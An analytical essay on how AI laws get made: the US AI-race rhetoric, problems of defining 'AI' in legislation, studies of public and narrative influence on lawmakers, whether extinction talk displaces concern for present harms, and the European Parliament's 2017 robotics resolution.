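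Politicians cited the AI race in support of many policies that had little in common. Roll Call found Republicans using it to argue for lighter regulation, more coal production and waivers of environmental rules for refineries that process critical minerals. A leading Democrat used it to argue for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, said that the competition was real but that people also used it "to unlock" policies that ought to stand on their own merits.

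This argument looks very much like Kingdon's solutions in search of a problem, because people wanted more coal long before they wanted more AI. It also works with almost any picture of AI, since chatbots, drones and hiring software all need chips and electricity. A legislator can still make the argument sincerely, fearing China while also noticing that the fear helps a favourite bill.

In September 2026, US leaders were still citing competition as a reason not to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the industry should slow down to let safety measures catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. President Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI wins", Superville and Tang report in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On the same day, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, rejected an emergency moratorium, saying that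 China would overtake the United States, according to Fox News' *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026).

By November, Trump was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Members of the newly elected Congress wanted stricter rules, but Londono points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026) that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto. In Kingdon's terms, both parties recognised the problem and there were many proposals, but the politics were the main uncertainty.

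### Can interests do without a picture?

One objection is that organised interests still need the public to accept what they want, so they need a picture of AI that people like. The American elections of 2026 offer some support for this. Two networks of super PACs, which are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found that they spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against a single candidate in New York. They then pulled back, and only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) reports that most of the Republicans they backed lost, but Democrats won both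 houses of Congress in the same election, so AI may have had little to do with those losses.

But companies can also pursue their interests by helping to elect friendly legislators, without having to change anyone's idea of AI. For *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (2026), Koltai analysed more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the ads often did not mention AI. The network that opposes stricter regulation had received $125 million from OpenAI's president and his wife and from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It paid for one ad praising a Democrat in Utah for fighting Trump's movement and another praising a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior".

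This probably works better in elections than in lawmaking. A company that lobbies over a chatbot bill, for example, has to talk about chatbots. Kingdon wrote that lobbyists bring arguments as well as numbers, and that the content of ideas is more than "mere smokescreens or rationalizations". On this account, a good picture helps a proposal survive but seldom creates it.

### Writing laws without the word "AI"

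People who blame drafting are less concerned with how an issue reaches a legislature than with the words that come out. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, argues that lawmakers should not use "AI" to set what a law covers. (The paper was later revised to discuss the European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI law.) Schuett starts from general principles of European and American law, such as the rule that people must be able to tell what the law requires of them, and derives six requirements for a legal definition:

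1. It should not be over-inclusive, meaning that it should not cover things that need no regulation.
2. It should not be under-inclusive, meaning that it should not leave out things that do.
3. It should be precise enough to show clearly whether a given case falls under it.
4. It should be understandable to people without expert knowledge.
5. It should be practicable, so that officials can apply it with little effort and the information they usually have.
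6. It should be flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Existing definitions of AI do badly on most of these criteria. If AI is anything that can achieve goals in the world, it includes game-playing programs, which hardly need regulating. The same definition arguably excludes a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car fails to achieve its goal. If AI is whatever does things that take human intelligence, someone has to define human intelligence. Schuett also thinks that popular culture may mislead people about what the term means, so popular pictures of AI play a small part in this account too.

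Schuett instead proposes starting with the risk and defining what causes it. The cause can be a technical approach (how a system is made), an application (what it is for) or a capability (what it can do). A law about racial bias in policing might cover facial recognition. A consumer protection law might distinguish between a virtual assistant that reminds people of birthdays and one that can buy things for them. The second assistant is an early description of an AI agent. The table shows whether Schuett judges that each kind of definition meets each requirement.

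| Requirement | Definitions of AI | Technical approaches | Applications | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | No | No | Yes | No |
| Not under-inclusive | No | No | No | No |
| Precise | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Understandable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Practicable | Debatable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible | Yes | Unknown | Debatable | Yes |

The alternatives are clearly more precise, but every kind of definition misses some systems that the law should cover. Schuett recommends combining elements, as in a law on "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning" (training on labelled examples). This makes the law more precise, but each added condition also makes it narrower. A police force could avoid that law by using facial recognition trained in another way.

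Some lawyers reply that all laws contain vague words and that courts manage to apply them. Schuett answers that "AI" is vaguer than most, and that leaving its meaning to judges only changes who has to solve the problem. Others think a general definition can work. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) praises the EU's definition as future-proof and neutral between technologies. Schuett, however, had called the term "AI" in the 2021 proposal an "empty shell" because the attached lists of techniques and uses determined what the law would cover.

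### Two trade-offs

Matt O'Shaughnessy, then at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks the right definition of AI depends on its purpose. His *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI* (2022) describes two choices that drafters face.

The first trade-off is between human and technical vocabulary. A definition that compares machines with human intelligence is imprecise, but it can cover new inventions. A technical definition gives companies and courts more certainty, but it goes out of date. For example, the OECD definition that Krafft and colleagues recommended refers to systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which arguably leaves out those that generate text and images. O'Shaughnessy therefore sees an advantage in the human comparisons that Krafft and colleagues distrusted.

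Drafters must also choose between a broad scope and a narrow one. A law limited to complex modern systems is easier to enforce, but simple software can do the same harm. In 2020, British regulators used decades-old statistical methods to work out students' grades after cancelling exams, and senior officials resigned after the outcry. O'Shaughnessy advises drafters to start broad and narrow the scope only when enforcement requires it or when a harm comes only from complex systems. A legislature could pass a broad definition and let an agency write precise ones for particular problems. Sometimes the legislature could do without a definition, for example by making companies liable for the harm itself.

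New York City's experience suggests that avoiding the word "AI" does not remove the problem of definition. In 2017 the city council set up a task force on "automated decision systems". One city agency objected that the task force's definition might include formulas in spreadsheets, and by the end of its eighteen months the task force had been reduced to working out which systems should get oversight. Canada had similar trouble with a term based on risk. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have governed "high-impact systems" but left their definition to later regulations, and *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) cites this as one reason the bill failed.

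### Dropping the term altogether

In March 2022, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology stopped using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. Its director explains in *Artifice and Intelligence* (Tucker, 2022) that companies had used these terms to sell data processing as something close to thought, and that the public had become ignorant of the technology and deferential to it. Tucker cites interviews by the FrameWorks Institute in which people treated predictive algorithms as a kind of fortune-telling.

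The centre set itself four rules: describe the technology specifically, say when secrecy prevents a proper description, name the company that makes it, and attribute actions to people, not machines. For example, it would write that states hire a company called ID.me, which uses Amazon's face-matching software, to check the identity of people claiming unemployment benefits, rather than that states "use AI" to do this. With the companies named, a legislator would know whom to call to a hearing.

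The Consumer Federation of America prefers the term "automated systems" and regards "AI" as a marketing term. The linguist Emily Bender, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that "AI" does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

Tucker's reasons differ from Schuett's. Schuett wants a law that courts can apply, while Tucker thinks the term itself gives people a false picture. Tucker's argument is therefore close to the view that pictures matter, and it also relies on a picture of what computers could soon do. Tucker wrote that there was "no indication" that computers which people reliably mistake for humans were close, eight months before ChatGPT came out. A drafter who had taken "matching images" as the typical case might have written a clear law that didn't cover chatbots.

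### Lists still depend on what people imagine

The main objection to the drafting view as a whole is that whoever writes the list of risks, uses or capabilities can include only what they think of. The OECD's definition avoided mentioning robots or human-like machines, but it still seems to reflect a time when the typical AI system predicted or recommended something.

One answer, which O'Shaughnessy stresses, is to make the list easy to change. Governments have several ways to do this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) distinguishes laws that rely on a written description from those that use a numerical threshold (such as the computing power used in training), the context of use, the kind of content produced, or formal designation by a public authority. Designation lets officials add a system that nobody foresaw when the law was passed.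 But they still have to notice the system, and the case of Seattle's licence-plate readers shows that they may not.

Drafters can also list risks that have not yet occurred. Schuett suggests that a law on AI more capable than people might cover "recursive self-improvement", defined as an agent's ability to improve its own performance repeatedly. But this definition also seems to cover a game-playing program that gets better with practice. Laws on the most advanced AI models face the same difficulty, and *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes the challenge of covering every system that poses significant risks without also covering harmless ones.

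### Where the three views disagree

The explanations can all be partly right, since a company might exploit a popular idea of what AI is to get a badly drafted law passed. But they differ on some points that evidence could settle.

One question is whether public attention moves lawmakers. If it does, the idea of AI that people get from the news can influence legislation. If legislators mostly respond to companies, party leaders or foreign rivals, that influence is much weaker, though legislators may still have their own ideas of AI. Schiff found public opinion mentioned as a factor in only 13 of the 63 federal documents, but elected legislators have more reason than agencies to care about it. Public attention matters less to those who blame drafting, because a popular law can still contain a bad definition.

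They also differ on how concerns compete. People who worry that killer robots distract from biased software assume that attention to one leaves less for the other. In Kingdon's account, concerns compete mainly for time on the government's agenda, so a person could worry about both risks while Congress dealt with neither. If concerns do not compete in people's minds, a vivid picture of one kind of AI does less damage than its critics fear. The two risks would still compete for time on the agenda, and a definition of AI would still need to cover both.

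The last difference between these explanations is whether anyone could see the gaps at the time. Suppose a legislature leaves out a risk that a witness had described. If members voted down an amendment that would have covered it, interests or honest disagreement explain the omission better than a lack of imagination does. If they meant to cover it but chose words that did not, poor drafting is to blame. The case for blaming a mistaken idea of AI is strongest when members had the warning but never seem to have connected it with what they called AI.

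## Studies of who influences lawmakers and whether one fear displaces another

Researchers have quantitative evidence on two of these disagreements: whether public attention influences lawmakers, and whether worry about one kind of AI reduces worry about another. The most detailed evidence on public attention comes from Twitter.

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether Congress talks more about AI when the public does. Schiff collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI to represent the public, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 New York Times articles containing "artificial intelligence", all from January 2017 to December 2019. Schiff used keyword lists to label each text with any of three frames it contained: innovation (economic growth and new industries), ethics (bias, transparency, rights and safety)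 and competition (mostly with China).

Comparing the totals would have been misleading. AI was a growing topic, so two counts of talk about it could easily rise together over three years even if neither affected the other. Schiff's main model therefore works, in effect, with changes from one week to the next. In simplified form:

$$\Delta C_t = \beta \, \Delta P_t + e_t$$

Here $C_t$ is the number of congressional tweets about AI in week $t$, $P_t$ is the number of public tweets, and $\Delta$ means the change since the week before. $e_t$ is everything else that affects Congress that week, and the full model, an ARIMA model, lets some of it carry over into the next week. Schiff measured public tweets in standard deviations. A standard deviation is a typical amount of variation, so a week one standard deviation above average is busy but not extreme.

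The estimate of $\beta$ was 1.49, so a rise of one standard deviation in public tweets went with about one and a half extra tweets from Congress that week. Schiff gives Congress's baseline as 6.66 tweets a week, which makes the increase 1.49 ÷ 6.66, or 22%. If the two were unrelated, an association this strong would turn up by chance about three times in a thousand. (Spread over three years, 1,477 tweets come to more than nine a week, so the baseline isn't the plain average of the whole set. Against the plain average, the increase would be about 16%.)

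### Which messages seemed to matter

When Schiff analyzed each frame separately, an increase in public tweets about innovation was associated with 20% more congressional tweets about innovation. The increase was 13% for ethics and 4% for competition, and neither was statistically significant. Schiff concluded that policymakers may listen to the public only when it talks about the economic side of AI.

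That conclusion is too strong for the evidence. An effect that isn't statistically significant can still be real, and the relevant comparison is between 20% and 13%. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 24 percentage points either way on that seven-point gap, so the study doesn't show whether talk of innovation influences Congress more than talk of ethics does.

In the other direction, an increase of one standard deviation in congressional tweets was associated with 753 more public tweets, or about 2% of the base of 31,322. Schiff takes the contrast between 22% and 2% as a sign that influence runs mainly from the public to Congress. But the two figures are largely the same association in different units, since they come from comparing the same weeks and are almost equally significant. A count of six or seven congressional tweets can easily jump by a fifth, while a count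 of 31,000 rarely does, so the percentages could be just as lopsided if some piece of news had moved both groups.

Schiff's second model is better evidence because it uses the order of events, predicting each group's messages from what the public, Congress and the New York Times had published in the previous two weeks. Public tweets accounted for 9 to 10% of the variation in congressional attention to AI, and Congress had no such influence on the public. The newspaper's influence on Congress was smaller and uncertain. The public may still simply react to news faster than congressional offices do. Schiff warns against treating the results as safe evidence of causation, since the models leave out elections and events that suddenly draw attention to an issue. A 2019 study of 100 policy topics by Barberá and colleagues had found that the general public did not lead Congress.

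The people who put #AI on their tweets in 2018 were also an unrepresentative sample of the public, and probably keener on the technology than most. The share of their messages about ethics rose only from 5 or 6% to 8% over the period, while in Congress it rose from almost nothing to about half. These people probably weren't what turned members of Congress towards the ethics of AI. Campaigners, academics or the members' own ideas of what AI is could have done so. The keywords can't distinguish between these explanations, because they show how a message framed AI but not what its writer pictured AI to be. A tweet about bias, for example, might have been about facial recognition or bail software.

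### No repeat since ChatGPT

Schiff's data end almost three years before ChatGPT's release, and nobody seems to have repeated the analysis for later years. The closest is a Swedish study, *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024), which analysed opinion pieces in leading newspapers from the early 2010s onwards. Its preliminary findings suggest that academics led the debate while politicians were relatively quiet. Opinion pieces show who is talking, but not whether legislators act on what they say. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, an American study presented in April 2026, looks at presidential speeches and congressional records, so it covers what politicians discuss rather than who influences them.

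The evidence about American state legislators is better, though it isn't about AI. *Bottom Up?* used more than 122 million tweets from 2018 and 2021 to follow which issues these legislators took up. It found that they responded consistently to debates in Congress, and it also found strong evidence that they responded to members of the public in their own states. If the same is true of AI, the public's idea of what AI is could matter more in the states, which have passed far more AI laws than Congress has.

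The results for Congress might well be different now. In 2018, few voters had knowingly used AI, and those who tweeted about it were mostly expressing an interest in technology. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that by September 2026, members of both parties were proposing AI legislation amid growing concern that developers could lose control of their models. That concern followed several cyber incidents, a kind of event that Schiff's models leave out.

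### Stories sent to state legislators

An experiment can avoid the problem of outside events because the researcher decides who hears what. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes one from late 2021. Working with a think tank, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators an invitation to a webinar on AI. Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random.

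Some of the emails told a story, one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition, and another about growing competition between the United States and China. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet. A control email only described the organisation and linked to its website. Schiff and Schiff counted legislators as engaged if they clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

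Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control email, and expert information did about as well. Schiff and Schiff's article does not give the underlying response rates, so the increase could be from 10% to 13%, or from 2% to 2.6%. The control email was also easy to outperform because it told legislators almost nothing about AI.

In both parties, emails about social and ethical harm did as well as those about the economy and foreign rivals. The experiment doesn't support the idea that lawmakers listen only to economic arguments. It is also a small test of how much a concrete picture of AI matters. The story of Williams's arrest involves a specific kind of AI, software that mistakes one man's face for another's, while a story about a race with China need not involve any particular system. If lawmakers needed a concrete picture before they would pay attention, the emails about social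 harm should have done better. But rivalry with China attracts interest for other reasons, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of a concrete picture.

Legislators in states with no AI laws were significantly more likely to engage, as were those in well-resourced legislatures. Schiff and Schiff find the second result awkward because the legislatures with the least information are the hardest to reach. These findings are about clicks, not bill sponsorship, so an email might change what a legislator reads without changing what any law covers.

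### The same system under different names

Legislators who take up the subject must choose a term for it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) tested whether the term alone changes what people think of a system. Most of their participants were British, and none were recruited as lawmakers.

In the first of two experiments, 397 people each saw one of ten terms and rated what it referred to. They rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like than "robot" (2.39 against 1.90 on a five-point scale) and harder for people to control. This counts against the view that robots are to blame for the idea that AI has a mind of its own. The participants also rated how well the system could do 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness, and the term made no significant difference to these ratings. Langer and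 colleagues suggest that the question, which asked for a comparison with humans, may have led people to think of every system as "not a human".

In the second experiment, 622 participants read a short story about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned Chris to check a machine part in a factory. In the other, it evaluated Chris's performance from recordings of calls with customers. The story described the decision-maker as "artificial intelligence", an "algorithm", one of four other kinds of system, or a human manager, and was otherwise the same. The table gives the average ratings from 1 to 7.

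| Who or what decides | Evaluating work: fairness | Evaluating work: trust | Assigning work: fairness | Assigning work: trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
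| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |

When the system evaluated work, people rated it lowest for both fairness and trust if the story called it "artificial intelligence". They rated the same system as significantly fairer, and trusted it more, when the story called it an algorithm or a statistical model. "Computer program" scored hardly any better than "artificial intelligence", so a more familiar name is not enough to reassure people. When the system assigned work, people trusted it least if it was called a statistical model, the name they had trusted most for evaluating work.

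Langer and colleagues speculate that the European Union's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI" would have attracted less attention as guidelines for trustworthy computer programs. They may be right, but in their study the task affected fairness ratings much more than the name did. Calling a system that evaluates work a statistical model instead of artificial intelligence raised its rating by about one point, while having "artificial intelligence" assign work instead of evaluating it raised the rating by more than two and a half. The researchers also expect names to matter less when people learn how a system works, as committee members might during a hearing. Participants judged whether a system was fair, not whether a law should cover it, and people might distrust something called AI without noticing that the benefits office uses it.

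### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

In May 2023, the heads of several leading AI companies signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Critics replied that such talk drew attention away from the harm AI was already doing. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, argued that putting hypothetical dangers first would redirect money and legislators' attention. This is the same blind-spot worry that was raised about killer robots, now applied to runaway superintelligence.

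Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about AI as a threat to humanity makes people less concerned about the harm it already causes. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with their opening lines, all about either AI as a threat to humanity, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, while a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups would differ in content but not in tone.

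All participants then rated the dangers. In the first experiment they rated AI's capability to cause each kind of harm, in the second how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be, and in the third all three. If fear of extinction displaces other worries, people who read about extinction should have rated immediate harms lower than the control group did. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines, in points on the scale shown.

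| What people rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed significant after correcting for the number of tests. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many, a few will look significant by chance.

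The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Five of the six effects on worry about immediate harms were increases, the opposite of what the critics predicted. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051, where the usual threshold is 0.05). That drop would be troubling on its own, but it did not recur in the larger third experiment. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points at most. People were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones to begin with, at least when they judged what AI could do and what was likely to happen.

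The experiments are convincing evidence against a large displacement effect in individuals, at least over a few minutes. They are weaker evidence against smaller or slower effects. Because the control group read nothing, any alarming headline may have made people warier of AI in general, which could have hidden a small displacement effect. Reading five headlines is also much less exposure than two years of news coverage. The rating scales let participants express high concern about every risk at once. Participants in the first two experiments also ranked the risks, which forced them to prioritize, but the published analysis of distraction relies on the ratings.

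In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense" of alertness to present ones. This leaves open whether such discussion draws attention away from present risks in a legislature.

### Committee time and money

The experiments do not test Kingdon's point that concerns compete for time on the government's agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on funding and regulatory attention unresolved. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. The review also suggests that describing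 AI as human-like may contribute by making speculative machines easy to imagine, but says this needs testing.

The critics' best example is the AI Safety Summit that the British government held in November 2023. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to catastrophe, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. Seats and hours at a summit are limited, so catastrophe did take time from the other subjects. The organisers justified this by saying that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

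President Biden's executive order on AI, issued days before the summit, covered discrimination, fraud, privacy and workers' jobs as well as dangerous capabilities. Groups concerned with present harms were not obviously losing money. In 2021 the Ford Foundation granted the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, and in August 2023 it granted the group $1.33 million over three years. The group might have received still more without the talk of extinction, and grant records alone cannot rule that out.

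AI also took up more of the agenda in the American states. Migineishvili and colleagues cite a count of state laws related to AI that rose from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024. They also cite Parinandi and colleagues, who found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The data in that study end in 2022, and Parinandi called the study already dated in an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Making AI Policy*.

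A broader survey of government documents gives a similar impression. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) keeps a collection of AI laws and proposals, and researchers had a language model classify more than 950 of them by the risks they cover. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the risks covered most often were governance failures, security weaknesses in AI systems, and lack of transparency. MIT's *Risk Subdomain*, based on the same collection, adds privacy and unreliable performance to the top five. The least covered risks include environmental harm, the concentration of power, and interactions between AI systems. Because privacy remains near the top, it seems less likely, though still possible, that talk of extinction crowded out environmental harm.

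The researchers chose their model after checking five against human reviewers on only six documents. MIT's *AI Governance Map* warns that the collection consists mostly of American government proposals, the majority of them federal. A proposal can easily list a dozen risks, so counting mentions is a poor way to find out which risks get an agency's staff and budget.

A fall in spending on present harms after 2023 would not by itself show that talk of extinction caused it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and examines whether each supposed effect happened, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it took anything away from work on current harms. Critics say, for instance, that such talk inflated hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the rush to build more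 powerful systems then made people worry about extinction. A convincing test would have to compare hearings, staff and budgets before and after 2023, and separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT, which was released only six months before the extinction statement.

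## Robots in the European Parliament's 2017 proposals and in arms talks

If lawmakers' picture of AI determines what they try to regulate, the effect should be easiest to see with robots, which people had imagined for centuries before anyone built one. Two efforts to write rules for robots are well documented. In 2017 the European Parliament asked for a law on robots, and since 2014 diplomats in Geneva have been discussing weapons that campaigners call "killer robots".

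The Parliament cannot propose EU laws, but it can ask the European Commission, the EU's executive, to do so. On 16 February 2017 members passed a resolution making such a request by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. The full text, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), opens with Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion and the Golem of Prague. In an unusually direct record of what legislators had in mind, members wrote that people had long fantasised about intelligent machines, "more often than not androids with human features".

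They then asked the Commission to define a "smart robot" by five characteristics:

- It becomes autonomous by using sensors or exchanging data with its surroundings.
- It learns from experience and interaction (members made this one optional).
- It has "at least a minor physical support".
- It adapts its behaviour to its surroundings.
- It is not alive in the biological sense.

So a smart robot needed a body but did not have to learn. Members had evidently thought about the physical requirement, because the draft of May 2016 required "a physical support" and the final version required only a minor one. If a server in a data centre counted as a minor physical support, as a lawyer could argue, the requirement would exclude no software, because all software runs on some machine.

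Many of the Parliament's proposals suited machines that move. Members wanted a register of advanced robots and a "black box" in each to record what it did and why. The resolution came with a model licence under which designers were to build in kill switches.

### Electronic persons

The Parliament was mainly concerned with who should pay when a robot hurts someone. If a robot has learned from experience, its victim may be unable to show that the maker or the owner did anything wrong. Under the EU's product liability law of 1985, the victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product, and a causal link between the two.

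Members suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, with a fund to pay victims of uninsured robots. Makers and owners who paid into a fund might have their liability limited. Their most famous suggestion was that the most sophisticated robots could eventually become "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they caused. A company is already a legal person in this sense, since it can own money and a court can order it to pay.

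Members of the European Parliament asked the Commission only to consider a specific legal status for robots, as one option among several and "in the long run". They wrote that, for now, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot".

The Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had commissioned a study of the draft from Nathalie Nevejans, a law scholar at the Université d'Artois in France. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), Nevejans urged lawmakers to "resist calls to establish a legal personality based on science fiction" and criticised the draft for mentioning robot consciousness and Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Nevejans also disliked the term "smart robot", partly because stories like that of the Golem had taught Europeans to fear intelligent machines. Members kept the term, the reference to Asimov's laws and the proposal for electronic persons.

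Nevejans did not object to the requirement that a robot have a physical body. Researchers generally define a robot as a physical machine, so that requirement is correct in a definition of "robot". It becomes a problem only if lawmakers use the definition to decide which AI a law covers. The definition also did not fit all the robots that members had discussed, because surgeons operate most surgical robots remotely and pilots on the ground fly most drones, so neither is very autonomous.

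In April 2018, more than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics sent the Commission an open letter, which Nevejans helped to organise, opposing electronic personality. They argued that the idea overestimated even the most advanced robots, and blamed this on science fiction and sensational news stories. They also saw no workable legal model. They argued that a robot with the status of a human being might acquire human rights, and that the company model did not fit robots because a company has people who run it and act for it. Some signatories suspected that manufacturers would use electronic persons to escape liability.

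These critics agreed that fiction had influenced the Parliament, but they thought it had led members to expect too much of robots. They did not complain that members had forgotten about software.

### What the Commission did instead

The Commission never proposed a law on robots. In 2018 it published a strategy for AI in general and appointed experts to advise on ethics and liability. In October 2020 the Parliament dropped its 2017 focus on machines with physical bodies and asked for liability rules covering activities driven by AI, whether "physical or virtual". It also dropped the idea of electronic persons, stating that AI systems did not need legal personality.

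European plans for AI first focused on liability, then shifted to rules that companies must meet before they sell a system, as Bertolini explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025). The AI Act contains most of those rules. The Commission proposed two laws on compensation in 2022, but only one passed.

The EU adopted the first, a revised Product Liability Directive, in 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product. It also gives victims better access to companies' evidence and lets courts presume a defect in some cases. Bertolini thinks it will still help few victims, because it applies only to products that are not as safe as people are entitled to expect.

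The second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue under national laws that require proof of fault. The Commission's examples included people who had been discriminated against by recruitment software, since a law about unsafe products gives them little help. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so that October. A study by Bertolini for the Legal Affairs Committee, which had started the robot debate, had recommended replacing the proposal with strict liability for high-risk AI. A single operator would have to pay for any harm, whether or not anyone was at fault.

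By 2026, European liability law did more for someone injured by a robot than for someone rejected by hiring software. Disagreement over policy explains this gap better than a mistaken picture of AI as robots does, even though critics of that picture would predict the same result. The Commission had understood the problem and written a remedy, but governments could not agree on it.

### Was software a blind spot in 2017?

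The resolution was a request, not a law, but the blind-spot test still applies to what members asked for. It easily meets the first condition because members themselves named several risks of software. They wrote that algorithmic decisions affected the choices of consumers, businesses, courts and public authorities, and needed human checks. They also mentioned discrimination by machine learning and the possibility that AI would one day surpass human intellect. Only some of the proposals left these risks out.

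| What the Parliament asked for | What it would cover |
|---|---|
| A register | Advanced robots |
| Compulsory insurance and a compensation fund | Robots, possibly only certain categories |
| Electronic personality | The most sophisticated autonomous robots |
| A law on liability | Robotics and AI |
| A European agency | Robotics and AI |
| A right to the reasons for a decision | Any decision made with the help of AI that substantially affects someone's life |

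Only the first three were limited to robots. The last, which members described as a principle of transparency, would have applied to a benefits algorithm with no body, though they proposed no way to enforce it. Members also foresaw a kind of AI agent and warned that existing contract law could not deal with machines that choose whom to trade with, negotiate terms and conclude contracts.

The register is more likely to reflect a blind spot. Members knew that software made decisions about people, and could have asked for a register of "robots and AI systems" used for important decisions. The insurance proposal is less likely to reflect one, because members modelled it on car insurance, and it is hard to say what an insurer would pay someone whom a computer had unfairly refused a job interview.

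Most clearly, the warning about emotional attachment left out companion chatbots. Members wanted special attention given to emotional connections between people and robots, particularly among children, the elderly and people with disabilities. People had confided in ELIZA, a text-only program, in the 1960s, so the risk did not require a physical robot. Members had used the phrase "robotics and AI" earlier in the same paragraph, and repeating it would have covered chatbots. However, such a warning would not have obliged anyone to act, so the narrower wording probably made little difference.

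The picture of a robot may not have caused all of these omissions. The Legal Affairs Committee chose to start with civil liability, which deals largely with injuries and damaged property, so it had good reason to think about machines that can cause them. That could explain the insurance scheme even if the picture of a robot had no influence. It does not explain why members considered only attachment to robots, and the robot picture is the most likely explanation for that.

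### Which jobs would robots take?

Members also predicted how automation would affect work, much as someone picturing a robot on an assembly line probably would. They expected lower-skilled jobs in labour-intensive sectors to be more vulnerable, and hoped automation would free people from monotonous manual labour for more creative tasks. They added that employment had grown significantly faster in occupations that used computers more.

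Later research gives office workers more reason to worry. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues estimated how much faster language models could make the tasks in each American occupation, and found that better-paid jobs were generally more exposed. Exposure does not necessarily lead to job losses, but there is some evidence of losses too. In 2025 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service. After generative AI spread, these young workers' employment fell by 13% relative to that of workers in less exposed occupations. There was no similar fall among older workers in the same jobs.

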